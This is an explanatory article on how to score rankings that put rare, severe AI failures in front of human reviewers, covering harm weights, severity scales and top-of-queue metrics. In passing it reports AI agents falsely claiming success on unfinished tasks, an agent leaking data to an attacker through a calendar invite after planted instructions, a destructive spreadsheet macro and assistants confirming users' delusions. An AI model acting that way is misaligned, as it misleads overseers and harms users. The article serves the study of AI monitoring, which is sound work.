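# Choosing metrics for ranking rare, severe AI failures for human review

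## What a review queue is and how one is judged

A review queue is a list of records for people to read, with those that seem most important first. Teams that run AI systems need such queues because the systems produce far more text than anyone can read. The records may be transcripts of conversations, logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or a mail client), or incident reports from users and outside experts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call reading every transcript impractical for large data sets and suggest automated scanners as one way to find cases for people to review. Regulators may soon face the same problem. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, expect reports of AI risks to exceed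 the capacity of the bodies that handle them. They cite the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards, which rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 a month by late 2023.

An item is one thing that a person can review: a transcript, an incident report, or a class of similar behaviours. Each item gets a priority score, and sorting by that score, highest first, produces the queue. Review capacity, written k, is the number of items people can review in a given period, such as a week. Reviewers read the first k items and stop. Any harm in the items below that cutoff remains, because nobody corrects the answer or warns the user. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies queues of AI answers awaiting a check, calls a wrong answer below the cutoff "exposed". A team can learn something about the unread items through a random audit, which means reading a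 few of them chosen at random.

The priority score reflects a judgment about what matters. Cebrian and colleagues scored risks by how easily people could encounter them and how much damage they could do, then simulated four ways of ordering the work: first come, first served; random; highest priority first; and a mixed order that spreads attention across types of risk. The two orders that used priority did better on high-impact risks, especially those that experts had identified, but they could neglect systemic problems that ordinary users reported.

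### Single transcripts and classes of behaviour

Which item should come first in a review queue depends on whether an item is a single transcript or a type of behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI in which AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour, rate each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and then group the problems into themes. In one conversation, the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that removed entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same unnecessary question. Almost anyone would rank the macro transcript first. Ranking the two behaviours is harder, because the total harm from a behaviour depends on how often it happens as well as how bad each case is. If the unnecessary question appeared in a tenth of all conversations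 and the destructive macro in only a handful, the question might do more harm in total.

A very rare failure can also create a lot of review work if a service is heavily used. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, on a scale from none to severe, for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe type, which includes confirming a user's delusions, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The model's ratings were generally close to a human's, falling within one level more than 95% of the time, but a one-level difference can separate a moderate case from a severe one, so the exact rate is somewhat uncertain.

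Nobody will read 76,000 transcripts a day, but software can group similar cases and summarise each group. Sharma and colleagues used this method to reduce 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion of beliefs to 132 short descriptions, which one person can read. Some systems instead include frequency in each failure's score. *CART* (2026), which attacks language models to find their faults, combines severity with "blast radius" (how widely the failure could spread), reproducibility, and the AI judge's confidence. A failure that can be reproduced on demand represents many future transcripts, so it makes sense to rank it higher.

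### Why accuracy is no guide

Accuracy, the share of items that a monitor labels correctly, is nearly useless for judging a monitor when failures are rare. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain a severe failure. Its monitor flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That produces about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 5,500 is a real case. If reviewers can read 500 alerts and choose them at random, they have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one severe failure. The monitor's accuracy is 95%, which is lower than the 99.999% a monitor would score by never flagging anything.

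The trouble is that prevalence, the share of all items that are severe failures, is only one in 100,000 here. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut its false alarms from 50,000 to nine. The same problem occurs in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site with one officer to respond to alarms and 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate near one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, the real share would fall to around 2%, and he thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

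The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is the mistake of judging a test without considering how common the condition is. It still makes monitors of AI systems look better than they are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors for agents that an attacker has turned against their users. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. But with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were real, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If half the sessions in a test set were attacks, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 80% of the alerts real. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

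Some recent benchmarks try to correct for this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests models as monitors, calculates what share of flags would be correct if 8% of cases were malicious. That is more realistic than an even split, though still thousands of times the prevalence in the invented case. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the number of alerts by how many a team can review, rather than by a target share of correct flags. A team that can read 500 of 50,000 transcripts needs a ranking to choose which 500, because yes-or-no flags don't settle that choice.

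### Two families of measure

A team can judge a queue's order only if it knows which items were truly severe. Teams therefore usually run a back-test, in which they take past items whose severity they have already established, rank them as if they were new, and score the ranking. There are two broad ways to score it.

One way to judge a queue is to look only at the part that people will read. Capture is the share of severe failures, or of total harm, that falls within the first k items. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports capture for agents that claim success on tasks they have not completed. When reviewers read the top 10% of runs, a simple text classifier caught 72% of these false successes, while the best AI judge caught 13%, only slightly more than the 10% or so expected from picking runs at random. Capture cannot reach 100% when there are more failures than reviewers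 can read. Park and colleagues, who report the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, ran one test with 360 wrong answers and room for 144 reviews, so even a perfect order would have left 60% of the errors unread. Capture also ignores order past the cutoff, so a severe failure just below position k counts as a miss, the same as one at the end of the queue.

The other way is to use a rank correlation to measure how closely the whole queue matches the order that true severity would give. Spearman's rho compares each item's position in the two lists, and Kendall's tau is based on how often the lists put the same item of a pair first. Each runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order, and unrelated lists average 0. Both measures use the whole list, but they give the back of the queue as much weight as the front. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation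 Coefficients*, warns that measures of this kind can miss differences that matter to people who see only the first few places. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes a familiar problem in which tau is low even though the two lists have nearly the same leaders. The opposite case is worse for safety teams, because tau can be high when the lists agree on thousands of trivial items but disagree on the few that matter. Top-heavy metrics are meant to fix this by giving more credit for correct order near the front.

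Measures of the whole ranking and measures of the top of the queue can agree. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) ranked the confident predictions of models trained on tables of data by how easily each would break if some of its evidence were missing. The ranking scored 0.915 on AUROC, which measures the whole list, and placed 88.9% of the brittle cases in the first 20% of the queue. Rankings by the models' own confidence, or by a related "energy" score, placed between 32% and 37% there. The choice of measure hardly matters with results like these, but it matters a great deal when the severe cases are few and account for most of the harm.

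### A worked data set

An invented set of 1,000 transcripts has both of those features. Reviewers can read 50 of them, so k = 50. Each transcript is assigned to a severity tier. The tiers rank failures from less to more severe but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Each tier therefore has a numerical harm weight, so that harms can be added up. The weights here rise tenfold from each tier to the next to keep the arithmetic easy. Finding defensible weights is a separate and harder problem.

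| Severity tier | Transcripts | Harm weight | Total harm | Share of all harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Minor | 80 | 1 | 80 | 5% |
| Moderate | 16 | 10 | 160 | 10% |
| Serious | 3 | 100 | 300 | 19% |
| Extreme | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,540 | |

A severe failure is an item in the top two tiers. There are four, for a prevalence of 0.4%. Those four hold 1,300 of the 1,540 units of harm, or 84%, and a single transcript holds 65%. Statisticians call a distribution like this skewed, or heavy-tailed. Cebrian and colleagues assumed the same general shape for the damage in their simulated reports, citing large public testing exercises in which a small fraction of the problems accounted for a disproportionate share of the risk. Because of this skew, a common fault can do less harm than a rare one. If all 80 minor transcripts showed the same fault,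 it would account for 80 units of harm, less than one serious transcript.

An ideal queue would put all four severe failures in its first 50 places. Reviewers who picked 50 transcripts at random would have a one in 20 chance of reading the extreme one.

We can compare two imperfect rankings of this set. Ranking A puts the four severe failures last, at positions 997 to 1,000, but sorts the other 996 transcripts perfectly, with the 16 moderate ones first, then the 80 minor ones, then the 900 harmless ones. An ordinary choice of signal can push a real queue toward this order. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A team that sorted its transcripts by user complaints would tend to put those conversations near the back, even though it would handle everyday annoyances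 well.

Ranking B has the extreme transcript at position 1 and the three serious ones at positions 2 to 4. The remaining 996 follow in random order, so a moderate failure is as likely to be at position 900 as at position 5. A team might get a ranking like this if it had built a very good detector for a few catastrophic behaviours and none for other failures.

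## Putting severity into numbers

To put severity into numbers, a team has to sort failures into tiers and then decide how much worse one tier is than another. Many published scales only define the tiers. In the invented data set, each tier counts ten times as much as the one below it, so the one extreme transcript outweighs the other 999 combined. A team that chose a smaller multiple would want reviewers to read different transcripts.

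### Why tier numbers cannot be added

Severity scales usually number their tiers, for example from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, a study of severity ratings for 1,498 AI incidents, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) warn that such labels rank the levels but do not justify treating the gaps between them as equal.

If a team numbers the tiers of the invented set from 0 to 4 and adds up the transcripts' scores, the 80 minor transcripts contribute 80 points, the 16 moderate ones 32, the three serious ones 9 and the extreme one 4. Minor failures make up 64% of the total and the extreme failure 3%, compared with 5% and 65% under the tenfold weights. Four minor failures count as much as one extreme failure, which hardly anyone would accept if asked. The sum would even make ranking A, which leaves all four severe failures at the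 back, look better than ranking B.

Averages have the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to spread 100 percentage points across five severity levels for each AI risk they knew about. Two risks, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers, tied with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The two confidence intervals overlap, but a reader who saw only the averages would not know that the estimates differed. MIT's web page of these results, *Severity Rankings*, sorts by the chance of catastrophic harm by default and offers the average as an option. The default is the better choice for anyone worried about rare disasters.

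Some researchers try to avoid weights. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a measure of harm that needs only the order of severity levels, and Giudici and colleagues apply a version of it to their incidents. Their score is the area under a curve on which the levels are evenly spaced, so it rises linearly with the average level. This seems to bring back the equal steps between levels that the method was meant to avoid.

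A team can sort a queue using only the order of the severity tiers, with the worst tier first. But it can't use that order to work out whether one serious failure matters more than 20 moderate ones, or what share of the total harm its reviewers caught.

### Three published scales

Published scales differ in what they rate and in how far apart their levels are. Saeri and colleagues used five levels for each of ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, all for large-scale harm. Owiredu-Ashley's *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an AI agent did in a single session after an attacker planted instructions in the material it was reading.

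| | Saeri and colleagues | *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | Owiredu-Ashley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Harm to society from a type of risk | Potential impact of an AI system | The worst action in one session |
| Levels | 5 | 6 | 7 (L0 to L6) |
| Bottom level | No harm, or a loss under $10,000 | A bad multi-car crash, or a $20 million theft | No harmful effect |
| Top level | Over a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion or more | A third world war | A chain of harmful actions that get worse |
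| Distance between levels | Mostly 100-fold in money, up to 10,000-fold in deaths | 34-fold, then 55-fold, and growing | Order only |

The steps on the first scale are uneven across types of harm. In the full table, which the research group MIT FutureTech publishes, "substantial" harm covers up to 99 deaths or $100 million, and "severe" harm covers up to a million deaths or $10 billion. One death therefore corresponds to about $1 million at the top of the substantial level, but to $10,000 at the top of the severe level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Their scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because during testing they raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after finding that some risks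 already cost more than $10 billion a year. They adapted their scale from an earlier one in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, where Mylius (2025) claims no equivalence between levels for different kinds of harm.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* sets its upper limits for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. Before rounding, the limits are 21, 21 × 34 = 714, and 714 × 55 = 39,270. Each step is larger than the last, to reflect how harm can cascade through a society.

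Neither of these scales would help much with everyday transcripts. The spreadsheet macro that destroyed a user's data would get the lowest rating on the first scale, the same as an annoying question, and fall below the bottom of the second, unless the data were worth more than $10,000. If an agent had run such a macro itself, Owiredu-Ashley's scale would rate the action L3, because it was irreversible but affected only the user. A reversible action that affected only the user would be L2. An action is L4 if it affects another person or a shared resource, and L5 if it gives someone new powers, such as access to a file.

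This scale can reveal failures that a yes-or-no label misses. In one test, Owiredu-Ashley removed an agent's email tool, and the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one session the agent had passed the information to the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defence, while the session was rated L4 on the severity scale. But the scale is limited because its levels depend on the kind of effect and not on its size, so deleting every file a user owns (L3) ranks below sending an attacker one unimportant file (L4).

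### Choosing harm weights

One way to find a weight is to ask how many minor failures you would leave unread to catch one serious failure. If the answer is 100, a serious failure has 100 times the weight of a minor one. Health researchers call this method the person trade-off, or equivalence of numbers, and use it to compare severe illness with mild illness. *Does it matter whose opinion we seek* applied it in face-to-face interviews and used the median respondent's preferences, which stops one extreme answer from setting the result.

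Asking for more trades than the weights require can reveal inconsistent answers. Someone who would trade ten minor failures for one moderate failure, and ten moderate failures for one serious one, should trade 100 minor failures for a serious one. If that person says 1,000, at least one of the answers is wrong, and it is better to find out before using them to sort a queue.

Some people won't trade a severe harm against any number of milder ones. In *Trading people versus trading time*, many participants wanted everyone with severe shortness of breath to be cured before anyone with moderate leg pain. No finite weight can express that view. A team that feels this way about extreme failures could review every suspected one first and use weights only to rank the rest. But enough false alarms among the suspected extreme failures would use up all of the team's review capacity.

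Weights can also be derived from the level of risk at which people would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At a risk of 20%, an unnecessary biopsy is four times as likely as a cancer, so his threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold probability p implies that a false negative is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* calls this ratio an exchange rate, the number of false positives worth one true positive.

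The same reasoning works for transcripts. A reviewer who would open a transcript only if it had at least a 10% chance of containing a moderate failure thinks that catching one is worth nine wasted reads. If the reviewer's minimum for a serious failure is 1%, catching one is worth 99 wasted reads, so a serious failure is about 11 times as bad as a moderate one. We can therefore get a harm weight by asking reviewers two questions about when they would open a transcript, which they may find easier to answer than a question about harm in the abstract.

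Road safety has severity weights backed by a lot of evidence. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, uses a six-level injury scale with weights of 0.003, 0.047, 0.105, 0.266, 0.593 and 1, where 1 is a death. A moderate injury counts about 16 times as much as a minor one, but a critical injury counts only about twice as much as a severe one. Under these weights, a death is as bad as 333 minor injuries, whereas using the level numbers 1 to 6 as weights would make it only as bad as six.

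The weights come from estimates of how much of a person's remaining healthy life each kind of injury takes away. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), analysts should report injuries and deaths separately as well as in total, because the values assigned to them come partly from different methods. They should also repeat the calculation with a high and a low value for a death. Both practices would suit a safety team, which has much weaker evidence for its weights. The team could report the number of severe failures found alongside the weighted total. It should also fix its weights before it sees any results, because changing them can change which ranking scores best.

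Some evidence supports steep weights. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries and found that perceived severity grew exponentially as content got worse. That fits a scale that multiplies at each step, though it doesn't show that the multiplier should be ten. Respondents in different countries also disagreed about which content was worse, so even the tiers may depend on who draws them up.

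### Harm that occurred and harm that could have followed

Suppose an agent tries to share a confidential file with an outsider and a permission check stops it. This is a near miss, meaning that only something outside the agent prevented harm. A team has to decide whether its severity tiers describe what happened or what could have happened.

Owiredu-Ashley's scale is based on what happened, but it gives blocked attempts their own level, L1, to keep them separate from harmless sessions. The same attempt would have been L5 if it had succeeded. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) bases severity on what could have happened. The researchers tested whether language models would repeat bad medical advice, and asked clinicians to rate the harm each piece of advice could do to a patient, on a World Health Organization scale from none to death.

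Choosing whether to rate what happened or what could have happened can change the labels a lot. Suppose five of the 900 harmless transcripts in the invented set are blocked attempts at serious damage. If the team rates what happened, the set still has four severe failures and 1,540 units of harm, but rating what could have happened raises those totals to nine and 2,040. If instead the extreme transcript were a blocked attempt, rating only what happened would remove it from the severe failures and cut the total harm to 540.

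Incident data show a similar effect. Giudici and colleagues studied MIT records that separately rate direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident description. By their measure, financial harm ranks fourth of ten categories on direct severity and first on inferred severity.

Outcome ratings are easier to check, and they suit a team whose job is to help the users who were harmed. Potential severity is better for a team that wants to fix faults before they do damage, because a permission check that stopped one agent may not be there when another tries the same thing. A back-test that used outcome ratings would also score a good ranking too low, because it would count every near miss at the front of the queue as an error.

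Potential severity is easy to exaggerate because, with enough imagination, a rater can see how almost any failure could have ended in disaster. One way to limit this is to rate what would have happened if the one control that stopped the failure had been missing and nothing else had gone wrong. The likelihood of that outcome belongs in the priority score. It is safest to record both actual and potential severity for each item, since neither can be worked out from the other later.

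### ERRORQUAKE and the shape of the tail

Once a team has severity scores, it can measure how quickly failures become rarer as severity increases. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) did this for factual errors by 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 10,000 questions from eight fields, and AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer gets 0, the wrong year for a major event gets 2, and an invented court case presented with complete confidence gets 4. These scores measure potential severity, because nobody acted on the answers.

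To describe the tail, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b·m

Here N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, a reflects the overall number of errors, and b is the tail slope. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means a heavier tail, so a larger share of errors is severe.

The slope, b, and the harm weights together determine which severity levels account for most of the harm. If each point on the scale makes an error ten times worse and ten times rarer, every point contributes the same total harm. With the same weights and b below 1, the most severe errors contribute the most. The invented set has 100 failures that are minor or worse and one that is extreme, which is three tiers above minor, so its slope is about 0.67 per tier. Its tenfold weights therefore put most of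 the harm in the extreme tier. If the weights only doubled at each tier, minor failures would account for 61% of the harm.

Wang looked for pairs of models whose error rates were within five percentage points of each other but whose tail slopes were clearly separate, meaning that the slopes' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Of 210 possible pairs, 85 met this test with human-consensus scores and 31 with the AI judges' scores alone. So models with similar error rates can make errors of quite different severity. In 17 of the 21 models, the frequency of errors fell more slowly with severity than it would on an exponential curve.

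The slope is an unreliable guide, however. Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which were both wrong 58.6% of the time but had slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. In Wang's table of errors scored 3 or higher, DeepSeek has 4,261 per million questions and Ministral 4,260, although their slopes would lead one to expect far more from DeepSeek. This is probably because the method chooses a separate starting point for each model's tail. In the full results, it measured DeepSeek's slope from 0.5 upwards and Ministral's only from 2.5. Counting major errors directly gives firmer support for Wang's general point, since 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in how many they made.

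The choice of starting point also reverses the study's finding about model size. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger models had heavier tails. The rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 on the judges' scores and −0.86 on human scores. When Wang started every tail at 1.5, the correlation on the judges' scores became +0.84. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, so fabrications form a larger share of the errors that remain. A larger share need not mean a larger number, since the smallest Gemma 3 model had about 63,000 major errors per million questions and the largest about 6,000.

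The nine-level severity scale stops at 4, so it can't distinguish a bad fabrication from a ruinous one, and "heavy-tailed" here means only that errors thin out more slowly than an exponential over the eight positive levels. The ranking of the models also changes with the number of levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.43, and with five levels the correlation fell to 0.16. But in a pilot study, a human rater could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels, so the ranking depends on distinctions that people struggle to make. A safety team with five severity tiers would do better to count the failures in its top tiers than to fit a slope.

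Wang also tested whether small errors can predict catastrophes, by fitting each model's slope on the two easiest groups of questions and using it to predict the number of major errors on the two hardest. The predictions got the order of the models partly right, with a rank correlation of 0.443, well short of the 0.75 target Wang had set. Only four of the 21 predicted counts came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and 17 were too low. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, but models made more errors at every level of severity on the hard ones.

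Severe errors also tend to differ in type from mild ones. In a sample that human experts classified, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 39% were fabrications. A detector trained on the plentiful mild errors might therefore have seen few fabrications.

### Can AI judges rate severity?

The scores used to rank a review queue usually come from AI judges. Wang's study measured agreement among AI judges and among human experts with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when a score depends mostly on who gave it. The average of three human experts' scores on 519 answers had an ICC of 0.85, compared with 0.545 for the average of two AI judges' scores.

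The humans outnumbered the judges, but a single human (0.66) was still more reliable than two judges together. Some of the gap may come from the sample, because Wang chose the 519 answers to cover the whole range of severity, which tends to raise an ICC.

Judges also overstate severity. A human who checked 340 answers that judges had scored at 2 decided that 33.5% of them deserved 0 or 0.5. The equivalent rate for human raters was 13.7%. The judges often gave too high a score to correct answers that had many caveats or used a different word for the same thing, such as "emperor" for "king". Adding more judges won't help much if they all make the same mistakes.

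The judges' scores separated the worst errors from middling ones less than human scores did. Wang gives this as the reason why judge scores distinguished 31 pairs of models, compared with 85 for human scores.

Exaggeration fills the front of a review queue with harmless items, and compression makes it hard to separate them from the severe ones. In Wang's pilot of 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a human rated as severe (2.5 or above), but only 18% of the answers they flagged at that level were severe by the human's rating. At that rate, a judge would flag about 22 transcripts in the invented set to catch the four severe failures. A team that can read 50 transcripts would find all four, but a team that can read only ten would find fewer than two on average if the scores were too compressed to rank the flagged transcripts. The perfect catch rate is weak evidence, since the percentages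 imply that the pilot contained only two severe answers.

Incident databases have the same difficulty. Mylius used a language model to rate reported incidents, and spot checks suggested that about 20% of the ratings were one or two levels away from a human's. If each level has ten times the weight of the one below, the estimated harm for those incidents is off by a factor of 10 or 100. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of this work, now reports that its model's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other.

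AI judges can agree closely overall and still misgrade the most severe cases. Owiredu-Ashley had three AI judges grade 188 agent sessions, and their agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But all three gave L4 to every session that belonged at L6. They detected that the agent had sent data to an outsider but missed that it then did something worse. Ranking by their scores would put these sessions behind every session graded L5. A simple program does better here if it is given the attacker's goal, because it can read the agent's log and check whether each harmful action was worse than the one before.

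## Measuring what the top of the queue catches

Once past transcripts have severity tiers and harm weights, a team can back-test a ranking by counting what it would have shown reviewers. Most of the measures come from fields with similar queues. Search engines are designed to put good results on the first page. Chemists use software to rank thousands of molecules as possible drugs, then test only the first few in a laboratory. Software companies rank files by how likely they are to contain a bug and inspect as many as they have time for.

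### Counting within the first k items

Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are severe failures. Recall at k is the share of all severe failures in the queue that appear in the first k items, and harm-weighted capture is the share of the queue's total harm that those items account for. Lift is precision divided by prevalence, so a lift of 3 means that severe failures are three times as common in the first k items as in the whole queue.

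In the formulas below, N is the number of items in the queue, S is the number of severe failures, and H is the total harm. Within the first k items, s is the number of severe failures and h is the harm. All four measures start at 0.

| Measure | Formula | Average under random order | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | s / k | S / N | S / k, or 1 if k is below S |
| Recall at k | s / S | k / N | 1, or k / S if k is below S |
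| Harm-weighted capture at k | h / H | k / N | Harm in the k worst items, divided by H |
| Lift at k | (s / k) ÷ (S / N) | 1 | N / k, or N / S if k is below S |

The invented set has 1,000 transcripts, including four severe failures, and 1,540 units of harm in total. Reviewers can read 50 transcripts. Ranking A's first 50 are the 16 moderate failures and 34 of the minor ones, for 160 + 34 = 194 units of harm. Ranking B's first 50 are all four severe failures, worth 1,300 units, and 46 transcripts chosen at random from the other 996. Those 996 contain 240 units, so the 46 add about 11 on average, for a total of about 1,311. A perfect ranking would put the four severe failures, the 16 moderate ones and 30 minor ones in the first 50, for 1,490 units.

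| At k = 50 | Random order | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.4% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Recall | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Harm-weighted capture | 5% | 12.6% | 85.1% | 96.8% |
| Lift | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Ranking B's precision of 8% is the highest any ranking could achieve, because there are only four severe failures for 50 places. Ranking A misses every severe failure but still does better than chance on harm-weighted capture, because it finds so many moderate ones. A team that reported only the weighted figure could mistake this result for progress.

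The 5% average for harm-weighted capture under random selection is also misleading, because it combines two very different outcomes. Reviewers who pick 50 transcripts at random miss the extreme one 19 times out of 20, and when they miss it, they catch less than 2% of the harm on average. When they include it, they catch about 67%.

### Why scores from different queues do not compare

A perfect ranking can get very different scores depending on how many items people review and how many severe failures there are. The table below assumes a perfect ranking of 1,000 transcripts in every case.

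| Severe failures | Reviews (k) | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 50 | 8% | 100% | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 100% | 10 |
| 40 | 50 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 10 |

If a team's precision at k rose from 8% to 80% between two months, the model under review might have started failing more often, with no improvement in the ranking. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter on search engines, warns that precision at k averages badly across searches because it depends on how many relevant documents each search has. It also calls precision at k the least stable of the common measures.

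Lift has a similar problem. Chemists call it the enrichment factor, and *The power metric* (Lopes, dos Santos and colleagues, 2017) describes it as probably the most used measure in their field. Its simulated rankings each had 10,000 molecules, of which 100 were active, meaning that they had the effect the chemists wanted. For one good ranking method, the first 0.5% of the list had an average lift of 33 and a recall of 16%, and the first 1% had a lift of 31 and a recall of 31%. Someone who saw only the recall figures might think the method had become twice as good.

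One remedy is to divide the result by its ceiling. Lopes and colleagues describe a "relative enrichment factor" that does this:

relative enrichment = 100 × s / (the smaller of k and S)

A perfect ranking then always scores 100. Search researchers get the same effect with R-precision, which sets k equal to the number of relevant items. A safety team can't do this, because its k depends on how many reviewers it employs. Neither method makes scores from two queues fully comparable, because the average score for a random order still varies. It is 5 in the first row of the table above and 10 in the last. A reader therefore needs to know the random-order average and the ceiling as well as the score.

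### What a fixed cutoff hides

Precision, recall and lift at a fixed cutoff k don't depend on the order of the first k items. Ranking B would have the same scores if its severe failures were at positions 47 to 50 instead of 1 to 4. The order doesn't matter if reviewers always finish all 50, but it matters a lot if they sometimes stop early or if users are being hurt while the transcripts wait.

Order after the cutoff doesn't affect the score either, although a team could catch a severe failure at position 51 by reading one more transcript, and would have to read everything to catch one at position 1,000. *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (Truchon and Bayly, 2007) makes both criticisms of the enrichment factor. Lopes and colleagues add that the enrichment factor cannot distinguish good methods from excellent ones once active molecules fill the front of the list.

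These measures also produce many ties. With four severe failures, recall can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) studies the same problem in reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item. It breaks ties by comparing the positions of the second relevant item, then the third, and so on until the two rankings differ.

Diaz's rule is a poor one for safety work. Suppose one ranking has its severe failures at positions 2, 4 and 900, and another has them at 2, 8 and 9. Under Diaz's rule, the first ranking is better because 4 comes before 8. But a team that can read only ten transcripts would catch all three failures only with the second. Diaz describes his approach as optimistic and risk-seeking, since it evaluates a ranking by how well it serves the user who benefits most.

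### The cumulative capture curve

A team can avoid choosing a single cutoff by plotting capture for every k. The horizontal axis is the number of items reviewed, and the vertical axis is the share of severe failures, or of harm, found so far. Random order gives a straight diagonal line on average, while a good ranking gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

Ranking B's harm curve reaches 65% after one transcript and 84% after four, then climbs slowly to 100%. Ranking A's reaches 10% after 16 transcripts and 16% after 96, then stays flat for 900 transcripts before jumping to 100% at the end. Increasing the number of reviews from 50 to 100 would catch about 3 percentage points more of the harm under ranking A and less than one point more under ranking B, so there is no good reason to hire more reviewers under either ranking.

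We can also use the curve to find how many reviews it takes to reach a given level of capture. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002), did this with five sets of search results. Ten documents in perfect order gave as much benefit as 30 from the best set or 90 from the worst. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025), a study of software bugs, similarly measures how much code developers must inspect to find 20% of the buggy lines.

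People who want one number often take the area under the curve. Guo, Shepperd and Li (2024), in *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors*, describe a popular version called Popt, which rescales the area so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

Popt = 1 − (best area − actual area) / (best area − worst area)

Applying this formula to harm in the invented set gives 0.15 for ranking A, 0.50 for random order and 0.93 for ranking B. These scores have no simple practical meaning. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) points out that a method with twice the Popt does not give its user twice the benefit.

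The area also includes parts of the queue that nobody will read. If the four severe failures are at positions 51 to 54, the rescaled area under the curve for severe failures is 0.95, but a team that reads 50 transcripts catches none of them. Truchon and Bayly show that this area, AUROC and the average position of the relevant items all have this weakness. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues, in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* (2009), explain that a few items found late cancel out the credit for items found early. A team could measure only the area up to a maximum number of reviews, but would have to choose that maximum.

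### Measures that discount later positions

Top-heavy metrics differ mainly in how fast the credit for each position falls towards the back of the queue.

Average precision is the oldest of the three in common use. For each severe failure, we calculate precision at that failure's position, and then we take the mean:

AP = (1/S) × Σ (i / rᵢ)

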